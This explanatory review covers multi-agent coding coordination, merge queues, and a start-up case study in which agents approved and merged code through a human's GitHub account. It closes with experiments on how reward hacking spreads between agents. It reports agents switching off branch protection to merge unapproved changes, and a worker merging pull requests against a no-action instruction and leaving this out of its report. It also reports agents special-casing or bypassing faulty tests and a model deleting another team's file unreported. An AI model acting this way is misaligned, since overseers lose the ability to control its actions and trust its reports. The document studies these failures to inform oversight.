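In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The agents could message each other and spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025 models), the pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent building both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

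Messages between the agents reduced textual conflicts but did not significantly affect success. The agents often used them to agree on who would edit which lines, without settling what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

The researchers read 50 failed runs and identified the main cause of the coordination breakdown in each. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations about the other agent's work, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. The sample is small and the percentages depend on the researchers' judgement, but the three causes are useful for sorting the newer evidence from ParallACT.

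In an expectation failure, one agent has explained what it is doing and the other carries on as if that work did not exist. In one run, an agent said exactly where it would insert shared filter settings. The other agent had this message but still wrote its code as though the settings would not be there. In a related problem in ParallACT, two agents could agree on a sound design and then each leave the merging to the other.

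A commitment failure occurs when an agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent in CooperBench promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it as finished, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner worked on a separate copy of the code and could not verify the report.

The Opus agents in ParallACT often tried to keep their agreements but failed. On contradictory tasks, 61% of the runs in which the agents had reached a concrete agreement still ended in a textual conflict, and only 19% of those runs succeeded. Sometimes both agents wrote the agreed design into the same function, and the two versions conflicted over differences as small as a variable name or the style of quotation mark.

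In a communication failure, the agents never exchange the information they need. An agent might ask which of two approaches its partner prefers, get no answer and carry on with a guess. In ParallACT, the main problem was timing. Most agents sent a message before they started editing, but recipients never read roughly a third of all messages, and read only 21% to 23% before making their own first edit. More than a quarter of messages arrived after the recipient had finished. A warning that `find_prices` now returns a list is of little use if the refund agent reads it after submitting its code.

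Faster message delivery alone would probably not solve this. In CooperBench, the software automatically placed each message in the recipient's next prompt, and pairs of agents that could communicate still did no better than pairs that could not.

Knowing the other agent's full request helped much more, raising success in ParallACT to 56% on contradictory pairs and 83% on complementary ones. In 85% of these conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents decided which of them would own the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one, although tasks where ownership was easy to settle may also have been easier in other ways. In 15% of runs, one agent implemented both requests while the other withdrew, which amounts to using a single agent.

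*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns the enforcement of agreements to the software that runs the agents. Agents record each interface in a fixed format, including the function's name, its inputs and the structure of its result. The software compares finished code with this record and rejects any mismatch it can prove. If an agent revises the agreement, the agents that depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version. In the shop example, the software could reject code that returns a list when the record specifies a dictionary. If the first agent then changed the record, the refund agent would have to read the new version before finishing.

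This checks what the agents did, so it doesn't depend on anyone remembering a message. Across five models and three benchmarks in which agents built whole programs from a description, teams using the system scored 28% higher in relative terms than teams that exchanged free-form messages. They also scored 11% higher than a single agent, but used 46% more tokens. Part of the gain may come from another feature, which shows agents their colleagues' findings when they open the relevant code. The interface check would miss the outdated prices in the shop's memory, because that conflict involves a rule about behaviour, not the structure of a result.

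### How often do real changes clash?

ParallACT can't answer this question, because the researchers chose pairs that would fail without coordination. Xia and colleagues tested both constructed and real changes in a benchmark called STALE, and got very different results for the two.

STALE counts only the failures that the combination causes. Let F_A be the set of tests that fail with change A alone, F_B the set that fails with change B alone, and F_AB the set that fails with both. The amount of interference is the number of tests in F_AB that are in neither F_A nor F_B:

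Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

For the constructed tasks, the researchers took 12 existing helper functions from Django. A script renamed each helper, gave it a new required input or changed what it returned, while GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the old version. One helper, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. GPT-5.5 wrote a function that removed spaces and hyphens and then called this helper, while the script renamed the helper. The two changes merged without a text conflict, but the new function called a name that no longer existed. The changes interfered with each other in 105 of 108 such runs (97%).

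A rate this high is close to guaranteed when one change breaks a function that the other has to use. The more informative result is that a short message describing the other change prevented most of the failures. With it, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) worked. The message was far more useful than most of those in ParallACT because it was accurate and complete, described a finished change and reached the agent before it wrote any code. Agents working at the same time can seldom send such a message because neither has finished. Even with the message, the agent sometimes edited the helper when the helper had a new required input, which caused a textual conflict.

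For the real changes, Xia and colleagues collected 417 pairs of merged Django pull requests that had edited at least one source file in common. Agents solved the two tasks in each pair separately, starting from the same revision. Only one of 834 runs showed interference, and it affected a single test.

The first count had been much higher because of a grading mistake. The researchers had run each change against the tests for its own task, but the combination against the tests for both. If a change broke the other task's tests by itself, the failure showed up only in the combination and looked like a conflict. Some agents had also edited the test files. Once the researchers discarded those edits and ran the same tests every time, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared. A team counting its own semantic conflicts could easily make the same mistake.

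The 97% figure is high by design and the one in 834 figure is probably too low, so neither estimates how often semantic conflicts happen in practice. The lower figure comes from tasks that people had already reviewed and merged. If two changes had clashed, the developers might have redesigned or abandoned one before it entered the project's history. The researchers also excluded pairs that conflicted textually, about 36% of the candidates in one batch, and could detect only failures that an existing test covered. The result still suggests that semantic conflicts are rare among changes that a careful project has already accepted. To learn how often they occur before that point, researchers would need records of agents working in parallel before anyone reviews or repairs their code.

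Even if any two changes rarely interfere, the risk for a whole batch can be high, because n open changes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair had an independent one-in-834 chance of interfering, about 8% of 12-change batches (66 pairs) would contain at least one interfering pair, as would about 61% of 40-change batches (780 pairs). These percentages only illustrate the growth, since the rate comes from a single event and most pairs of changes don't share a file.

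*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) looks at agents' work before review. Up to five agents edited one document at the same time, as people do in an online text editor, and the software merged their edits automatically. This rules out textual conflicts that someone has to resolve, and none occurred in 600 runs. But an inspection of 60 runs suggested that 5% to 10% contained semantic conflicts, such as the same item declared twice or mismatched types. That estimate is unreliable because the paper also reports rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average out to 5–10%. Still, removing textual conflicts clearly did not remove semantic ones. It may also remove a useful sign that two agents are working on the same thing.

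### What a merge queue catches and misses

A team doesn't have to predict which changes will clash if it tests the combination before it reaches main. A merge queue automates this. In the version that GitHub describes, it works as follows:

1. **Order the changes.** Pull requests that have passed their required checks join the queue in order of arrival.
2. **Build the combination.** For each pull request, GitHub creates a temporary branch from the latest main, all the changes ahead of it in the queue and the new change.
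3. **Test it.** The required checks run on each temporary branch, often on several branches at once.
4. **Merge or eject.** If the checks pass, the changes go into main. If a check fails or times out, or the text conflicts, the pull request leaves the queue. GitHub then rebuilds the branches behind it without that change and tests them again.

If the pull request that makes `find_prices` return a list is first in the queue and the refund function is second, the first temporary branch passes its tests. On the second, the refund function's test receives a list and fails, so GitHub ejects the refund function and merges the list change. GitHub would eject whichever of the two came second, even though neither agent made a mistake on its own branch.

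This works only because the refund test calls the real `find_prices`. If the agent had replaced it with a mock that returns a dictionary, the test would also pass on the combined revision. The queue would then merge both changes, and the error would reach customers.

Tests would probably miss the conflict over stored prices too. The first agent's tests would check that updating one price deletes the old copy, and the second agent's tests would check that the bulk update reaches the database. To expose the conflict, a test has to look up a price, run the bulk update and look up the price again. Neither agent had a reason to write that test, because neither knew about the other's change. Existing tests are therefore least likely to cover the interactions between new changes. A person or agent who has read both changes could write the missing test before the merge.

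Teams can also set GitHub's merge queue to merge a group that includes a pull request with a failed check, as long as the last pull request in the group passes. This stops unreliable tests from holding up the queue, but if a conflict causes failures only occasionally, for instance because it depends on timing, the last run could pass and the conflict could reach main.

Testing combinations also takes machine time, which can run short when many agents submit changes. In a scenario from *Worse Together* (2026), agents responsible for four pull requests share one test machine before a release. They need 130 minutes of testing and have 105, so the best plan drops one change. Every ejection makes such a shortage worse, because the branches behind the ejected change need new tests.

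An agent that reads the whole queue could in principle make better choices than a rule that takes changes in order of arrival. For example, if two changes work only together, a queue that tests them one at a time will reject them both. In *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on queues made from 581 pull requests, which the researchers wrote for 18 real repositories. Many of the changes depended on each other or conflicted, and some combinations passed the public tests but failed hidden checks. The models chose which changes to merge and in what order. Each model's score for a group of related changes was the share of the largest safe set that it delivered, or zero if it merged anything unsafe.

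The best model scored 66.6%, compared with 53.1% for the best method that handled one pull request at a time. But only 8 of 324 runs got a whole queue exactly right, and the models identified 35% to 58% of the relations between changes, weighted by how much each relation mattered for a safe merge. Xiong and colleagues designed the queues to be full of interacting changes, so an ordinary queue should be easier. On queues like these, though, a team that relied on the agent's plan and the public tests would merge some combinations that break the program.

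## Approvals that do not show a check took place

A merge queue can rerun the tests on the combined code, but it can't repeat the review. Branch protection relies instead on approvals reviewers have already given, and it counts an unchecked approval, one with no known review behind it, the same as any other.

### What an approval record contains

When a reviewer approves a pull request on GitHub, the platform stores the account, the revision, the state of the review and the time. For the discount rule, the record could look like this:

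| Field | Entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The lead developer's | Whether the developer or an agent decided to approve |
| Revision | a41f9c2 | Whether anyone read it |
| State | Approved | Whether the reviewer attached a condition |
| Time | 14:32 | How long the review took |

A reviewer can approve a pull request on GitHub without writing an explanation. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, a program submitting a review must include text only if it comments or requests changes. If the program doesn't name a revision, which is also optional, GitHub attaches the review to the latest commit. Suppose a reviewer reads the discount rule, and the coding agent pushes two more lines before a program submits the approval without naming a revision. GitHub then attaches the approval to a commit that the reviewer never saw.

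Many teams use approval records to enforce separation of duties, the rule that no one may approve their own change. GitHub checks this by comparing the author's account with the approver's. This works as long as each account represents one person, but agents can also act through people's accounts.

### A start-up where agents used people's accounts

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case at Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds software for analysing borrowers' confidential financial documents. In September 2026 the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its controls, and had to explain how every change reached its product. Adam Manji, its technical lead, was running many sessions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code at once, mostly through his own GitHub account.

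Manji's agents had four roles. An orchestrator tracked the work, wrote instructions for other agents and ran the merges. A project-management agent reviewed pull requests in advance and passed on approvals. "Lane" agents each handled one feature or data task, and "workers" carried out single steps for other agents. The team's two other engineers also used agents, through the engineers' own accounts. No agent had its own account, and Manji's account could approve changes, merge them and alter branch protection.

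The company's rule required pull requests to pass a check and receive approval from an account other than the author's. When an engineer opened a pull request, the project-management agent reviewed it, confirmed that the tests had passed and approved it through Manji's account. GitHub recorded the approval as the technical lead's.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them (84%) with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line crediting the agent. The other 428 had no marker but came from his account. He could check 342 of those, and saved transcripts confirmed that an agent had opened 330.

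Manji compared GitHub's records with about 2,240 saved session files to find out who had approved and merged the changes. He searched the files for commands that approve or merge a pull request, and matched each command with the event that followed it on GitHub within ten minutes, or within four hours if the command ran a script that waits for tests. He checked 30 of the matches by hand and found one error.

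After the team began working under the rule on 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, not counting those from a bot that updates outside software. An agent submitted each of the 86 approvals. Agents or their scripts also made 310 of the 317 merges from his account, and he found no command for the other seven.

### Checking whether each merge met the rule

Manji then tested whether each merge had the evidence that the rule demanded. He calls this evidence the core gate property, and it can be checked from GitHub's records as follows:

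1. **Find the final revision.** Take the last commit on the pull request's branch before the merge.
2. **Look for a valid approval.** An account other than the author's must have approved exactly this revision before the merge. The approval must be that reviewer's latest review, and it must still stand.
3. **Find the relevant test run.** List every run of the required check on this revision that started before the merge, and take the one that started last. If there is none, the merge fails the test.
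4. **Check the result.** That run must have succeeded and finished before the merge.
5. **Combine the answers.** The merge has the core gate property only if it has both a valid approval and a valid test run.

By default, GitHub returns only the latest attempt of a check, so a rerun that passes after the merge could hide an earlier failure. Manji therefore retrieved every attempt. The analysis took about a thousand data requests, few enough for a team to repeat it regularly.

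If branch protection is on, it should already block any merge without this evidence. The test doesn't rely on the protection having worked, so it can find merges that got around it.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

Two merges from 14 October illustrate the test. Agents had redesigned part of the product's interface in a stack of eight pull requests. The bottom one, number 1337, was to merge into main, and each of the others into the branch of the one below it. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review for each.

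The orchestrator planned to merge the stack together from the top down, then merge the combined change into main after a final review. It ran one command that merged the upper seven pull requests in 58 seconds. The first merge put the top pull request into the branch of number 1344. This added a new latest commit to that branch, but the engineer's approval was still for the previous one. A few seconds later, the command merged number 1344 into the next branch down, which made the approval there out of date too. Six of the seven merges went ahead with approvals of superseded revisions.

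| | Number 1337 | Number 1344 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Main | The next branch in the stack |
| Approval of the final revision | 17:51:59 | None, only of an earlier revision |
| Required check on the final revision | 18:06:05 to 18:06:30 | Started at 17:27:29 |
| Merge | 18:06:44 | 17:16:56 |
| Core gate property | Yes | No |

Pull request 1344 fails on two counts, because it had no approval of its final revision and its check started more than ten minutes after the merge. The checks on all six pull requests eventually passed, but they could not have prevented the merges.

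None of this broke the company's rule. Branch protection covered only main and the production branch, from which the company deployed its software, and Manji considers it reasonable to combine a stack first and check the result. The protection worked when the combined change reached main, because GitHub had withdrawn the approval of number 1337 after its contents changed, and the engineer had to approve it again. By then it contained 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and the record does not show whether the engineer read them as closely as the eight separate parts.

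The history can still mislead an outsider. It shows seven merges by the technical lead, six of them with approvals that look valid until someone compares the revisions.

Stale approvals were also common on protected branches, but GitHub withdrew them when the code changed. From 28 September, it withdrew 106 approvals, affecting a quarter of the pull requests. Reviewers approved the final revision of all but one of these pull requests before the merge. In 29 cases, the new commit had only brought the branch up to date with main. One engineer told Manji that approving again after such an update, when the proposed change was the same, took "close to zero effort". That is sensible, but it means that an approval of the final revision may involve almost no reading.

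### The 71 approvals

The company left the protection on from 3 October. All 263 merges into main after that date, excluding the update bot's, had the core gate property. An engineer's account approved 192 of them. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent submitted it each time. On 57 of those 71, markers showed that an engineer's agent had worked on the change. In GitHub's record, these 57 looked like one person checking another's work, although one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval.

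Manji made some of the decisions about changes himself and had an agent pass them on. He left others to agents, with instructions to review the changes critically. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish how many of the 71 changes entered the program without a human decision. The number could be anywhere from none to all 71, though Manji's description suggests a mixture.

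The transcripts show that the project-management agent reviewed pull requests before approving them. It usually approved them through a script that first confirmed that every check on the exact revision had passed. But the agents on both sides of the review ran Claude Code, so they may have shared blind spots, as two sessions of the same model often do. An auditor who saw only GitHub's record would think a second person had approved each of these changes. By 16 October, 43 of them had reached production.

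The other 192 merges aren't a reliable comparison group, because agents may also have prepared some of the engineers' approvals. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he asked them. One said that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. Asked to rate the statement that they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer gave it 3 out of 5 and the other gave it 4.

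Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it. The first ran a test five times on a local computer, and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. The second mentioned trying boundary values, which is how a reviewer would catch the wrong limit in the discount rule. These answers suggest that a person can be useful without reading every line. But a person who only checks an agent's findings can still miss whatever the agent missed, and GitHub's record looks the same for both kinds of review.

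### When agents switched the protection off

The credentials that let agents approve changes through Manji's account also let them change the approval rules. On 25 September, an agent extended the approval requirement to administrators, who until then could merge without it. About an hour later, another agent removed the extension. It and its workers then merged nine unapproved pull requests as administrators before restoring the extension two hours later.

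On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. The next day, the company recorded an emergency change while it fixed security problems. Agents' scripts then lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and put it back immediately afterwards.

Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 merges into main or production lacked the evidence the rule required. Thirteen received an approval afterwards, and four never did. Manji counts all 17 as violations, but ones made under deliberate exceptions. The transcripts link every unapproved merge into a protected branch during those days to a change in the protection settings.

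These exceptions would be easy to miss later. GitHub's settings page shows the current rules, and the company's GitHub plan didn't include access to the audit log that records past changes. Anyone who counted approvals without checking their times could also mistake one given after the merge for one given before it. Manji could reconstruct the changes only because the agents' transcripts had survived. Claude Code deletes these transcripts after about 30 days, and they don't show changes made on GitHub's website.

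### A failed check recorded as a pass

While the protection was off, the merge script was the only safeguard, and on 1 October it failed. After a failed job was rerun, the script read a pull request's combined status instead of the result of the required check on the final revision. It therefore treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests. The company's change log listed all four as passing, but three had failed the required check and the fourth had no run that started before the merge.

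The four changes may have been fine. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so they probably didn't cause the failure. But the log listed the checks as passed, with no sign that anyone had considered this. The company later changed the script to read the required check itself.

### Conditions and instructions that nothing enforced

On 16 October, just after the study period ended, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that was wrong but would otherwise pass as valid. The engineer wrote this condition into the review, but GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals. Manji's account merged both pull requests into main with the condition unmet. The engineer later opened a separate pull request with the fix for one of them.

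The same could happen with the discount rule. A reviewer might approve the change and write "approved, once an order of exactly €100 gets the discount". GitHub checks only the review's state, so the condition has no effect unless whoever merges the change reads the text and acts on it. A script that merges every approved pull request won't do that. The merge would still pass Manji's test, which also checks only the state.

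Instructions to agents were no more reliable. On 19 August, a worker was assigned to research and report, with an explicit instruction to take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report did not reveal this, and the team found out from a routine query. The transcript was gone by the time of the study, so Manji's account comes from an incident record that the team wrote the same day.

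The protection the company later put in place would stop such an agent from merging an unapproved change into main, but not from merging an approved one against its instructions, because GitHub checks what the account may do, not what the agent was told. The company responded to mistakes like this mainly by writing more instructions. Of the 45 standing corrections it recorded between 21 September and 8 October, three were fully backed by a technical barrier and seven were partly backed. The other 35 existed only as text, and worked only if a later agent received the file and followed it.

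### Old weaknesses, used more often

Manji argues that agents did not create new kinds of control failure. People shared logins, ignored written rules and wrote scripts that misread test results long before they had coding agents. In his view, agents triggered these weaknesses more often, each time while working through a person's account. He also points out that a person could have merged the stack just as quickly with the same command.

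The first part of this argument is convincing, since every failure in the study has an obvious human precedent. The second part is plausible, but the study can't measure it. Agents were already doing most of the work when the repository began, so there is no period without them to compare. The company also changed its rules, tests and way of merging within the same few weeks.

Frequency can still matter a lot in practice. A manager who occasionally asks an assistant to click "approve" weakens the record a little. When agents submit all 86 of a manager's approvals, the record provides no evidence that the manager looked.

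The study has other limits. It covers one repository at a firm with three engineers, and the period with full protection lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and managed the two engineers who answered his questions. Claude helped analyse the data and draft the paper, though Manji says he checked every figure. The dates and causes of the protection changes come partly from a log that agents helped write, and that log wrongly listed the four merges of 1 October as passing. Nobody outside the company can repeat the full analysis, because the transcripts and code are confidential.

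These weaknesses affect the details more than the main finding. Manji had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little his own approvals showed, especially before an audit. The finding also depends mostly on the fact that GitHub stores an approval the same way whether a person or an agent submits it through an account. But the 27% describes how one company divided its work, and the share could be much higher or lower at other companies. The study also didn't compare defects in the 71 changes with defects in the rest, so it doesn't show that unchecked approvals let more bugs through.

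### Do approvals from GitHub's own agents count?

GitHub's rules for its own agents apply only when it can recognise an agent as its own. The table shows how GitHub treats different approvals when a team requires at least one.

| Who approves | Does the approval count? |
|---|---|
| Copilot, with default settings | No |
| Copilot, with approvals turned on | Yes, until someone pushes new commits |
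| The person who asked Copilot to write the change | No |
| An agent using the account of someone with the right to approve | Yes, as that person's approval |

According to GitHub, Copilot leaves its review as a comment by default. Each review includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but the assessment does not affect whether the platform allows the merge. The setting that lets Copilot's approvals count is still in public preview.

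The rule in the third row prevents one person from controlling both the request and the approval. If a developer asks Copilot for the discount rule, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval and requires someone else's. GitHub doesn't specify whether Copilot's reviewer can provide that approval when a team has turned on its approvals. If it can, GitHub's coding agent could write a change and GitHub's review agent could supply the only approval it needs.

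This safeguard also depends on GitHub identifying Copilot as the author of the change. If a developer uses Claude Code through a personal account, GitHub lists the developer as the author. Any colleague's account can then approve the change, including one that another agent is using, as happened at Bashi AI. In November 2026, GitHub added fields to its records that explicitly identify Copilot's reviews and can show how much effort each review used. These fields make Copilot's approvals easier to tell apart from a person's, but they don't identify other agents using a person's account.

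A Copilot approval that counts may also cover less than it seems to. GitHub notes that Copilot does not review certain types of file, including those such as package.json that list the outside software a program uses, so its approval of a pull request does not cover those files. Copilot also reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so that teams can try out new instructions before merging them. A coding agent could therefore change how Copilot reviews its work by editing the instructions in the same pull request.

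### Approval without a review

Anthropic's Code Review leaves approval to others, but Claude Ship, which the company introduced on 23 November 2026, can approve changes (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Ship*). It is a set of three agents. One reviews pull requests, another repairs failed checks and resolves merge conflicts, and the third can approve the result.

The third agent follows a policy file in the repository that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve them. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns that a rule letting Claude approve changes doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. If a branch requires one approval, GitHub can count Claude's. Teams can prevent this by adding a condition to the policy that Claude may approve only after its Code Review has passed.

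The policy's count of people can also be misleading, because the author of a change can fill one of the "seats" it counts. A policy with one seat therefore doesn't require anyone else to look at the change. With no seats, a bot's change can go into the main branch without any person having seen it.

Suppose the web shop sets its pricing code to zero seats, lets Claude approve changes there and forgets to ask for a review first. A bot opens a pull request with the wrong discount limit. Claude approves the change because the policy allows it, and GitHub counts the approval. The record contains an account, a revision, a state and a time, the same fields it would contain if a colleague had spent an hour checking the prices.

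## How conclusions and cheating spread between agents

Two agents can make the same mistake because similar training left them with the same blind spot, or because one read what the other wrote. These cases can look identical in a log, but a team can tell them apart by rerunning the second agent without the first one's output. The mistake will recur if it came from a shared blind spot, and should mostly disappear if it was copied.

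Copying can also do more damage among coding agents than among reviewers, because each coding agent that picks up a bad practice can add new defects to the program. When a reviewer copies another's approval, the damage is limited, since at worst the second review adds nothing. In the earlier example, where a tenth of defects were hard to catch, two reviewers who never communicated both missed 6.8% of defects. If the second had always agreed with the first, this would have risen to 10%, the rate for one reviewer alone.

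### From a summary to a fact

Suppose the coding agent repeats its misreading of the discount rule, "more than €100", in its summary and adds that it has tested the edge cases. The review agent assumes the summary is right, finds that the code matches it, and reports that the pricing logic is correct. The orchestrator has a positive review and a passed check, so it writes in the shared notes that the discount limit is verified, without opening the code. The next day, an agent working on invoices reads the notes and uses the same limit.

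The agents stated the claim more firmly at each handover without any new evidence. Only the coding agent had read the owner's request, so even a reviewer in a fresh session would inherit its mistake. Anyone who later checks why the team trusted the limit will find that the notes cite the review, which cites the summary, which cites no source.

### How often agents cheat on their own

Agents can misread a request by mistake, but they also cheat. In reward hacking, an agent satisfies whatever grades its work without doing the work properly, for instance by disabling a failing test. Models differ widely in how often they do this, even before they have seen another agent do it.

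The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results for models with the highest and lowest rates.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
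| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The top and bottom models differ by a factor of almost 80. Small differences between models are much less meaningful, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's count also includes behavior other than rigging tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

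Even if each agent rarely cheats, the chance that at least one does grows with the number of agents. If 20 agents each cheat independently in 0.8% of runs, the chance that at least one cheats in a given round is about 15%. At 4.1%, it is about 57%. These figures are only illustrative, because everyday tasks may offer fewer temptations than a test of cheating does, but a team with many agents should expect one to cheat eventually.

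### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on what happens after the first cheat. Vaid preregistered each one, fixing its design and main analysis in writing before running it. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, where each model session that submitted work counts as one agent per round. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for 16,129 of these agents, and the results below are for that model unless another is named.

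Each agent received a programming problem and a file of visible tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited changing or bypassing tests and writing special cases for test inputs. If the task was impossible, agents were to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could either abort or submit correct code that failed the test.

A submission counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input. A general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and AI readers then checked all of these and a tenth of the rest without knowing which condition each came from.

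When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated when their instructions left the sentence out.

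Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because agents were not randomly assigned to see one. Early and later agents may both cheat more often on some problems, whether or not the later agents see a cheat. Vaid avoided this bias in a later experiment by planting the records.

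| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, and one example produced most of it. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

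### Why rejecting a cheat does not stop it

When the system accepts one agent's cheat, other agents get a sign that cheating is tolerated, along with code that passes a test no honest program can pass. If the system rejects the cheat, they don't get that sign, but they still get the code.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided its label. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record (34%) cheated themselves. In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied the cheat after reading that a teammate had been penalised for it.

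Other results support both explanations. When single agents saw a working cheat with no author and no label, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 of 60, which suggests that the code alone has some effect. In their written reasoning, agents also often cited the cheat's acceptance as a reason to copy it. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because a model's stated reasons can omit the real ones.

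Warnings from honest agents worked better, but only before the cheat had been accepted. When the record had no labels, a team chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84. In a separate comparison, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. The warning's location also mattered, since a note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference.

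### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of other agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. With warnings, the share reached only 12%. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

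Cheating spread through the networks on only one of the two problems tested. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Two problems are too few to show how often cheating would spread this way. Some agents also cheated without seeing others do it. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty.

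### How close is this to real software testing?

Real repositories contain tests that expect the wrong answer, like the copied test that blocks a correct fix to the discount rule. An agent could pass that test by returning 100 for that one input. The green check on a merged pull request is the everyday equivalent of the "accepted" label.

But no honest code could pass in Vaid's tasks, so every accepted example was a cheat. In most projects, the great majority of passing code is honest. Vaid's agents also usually saw teammates' solutions to the same problem, while agents in a shared repository mostly work on different problems.

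Two experiments came closer to that situation by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. Starting a new session removed most of the effect, but merged code stays in the repository, where later sessions can find it.

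Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied whether models copy cheating from one task to another. They trained small open models with a grader that could be fooled, until the models cheated often. They then gave 14 other models the trained models' passing submissions as examples for new tasks. With ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

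This nearly reverses Vaid's ranking, in which every OpenAI model copied cheats and the one Claude model never did. The two studies used different model versions and different kinds of cheat, so neither shows that one company's models are generally immune. Most of the open models also had rates near zero, though Hu and colleagues note that a low rate can mean a model could not carry out the cheat.

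Cheating sometimes continued after the trained model had left. Hu and colleagues built chains in which each agent saw only the passing work of the one before. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally reduced the share of cheats. On tasks that a model rarely solved honestly, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some. In one group of chains, justifications for the cheat also became more common and more persuasive along the chain, much as the claim about the discount limit became firmer at each handover.

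A simplified version of their model shows why hard tasks are worse. Let k be the number of passing examples that an agent sees, a the chance that it cheats when one of them is a cheat, and s the chance that it solves the task honestly when none is. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing work changes at each step by a factor of about:

ka / s

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the factor is 0.6 for an agent that solves 80% of tasks honestly, so the cheats die out. For an agent that solves only 30%, the factor is 1.7 and the cheats spread. A team could therefore see no contagion on routine work but a lot on tasks its agents find hard.

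Cheating can also distort the decisions of agents that don't cheat. Hu and colleagues found that orchestrators could favour cheating agents when assigning work, presumably for their better pass records, and that cheats survived when a system chose among several candidate programs. Code review reduced the number of cheats delivered, but separate review agents also rejected some genuine solutions. Agents can also collude deliberately. *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* reports signs that some models with an incentive to sabotage code prefer reviewers with the same incentive.

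### Teams that compromise with their expert

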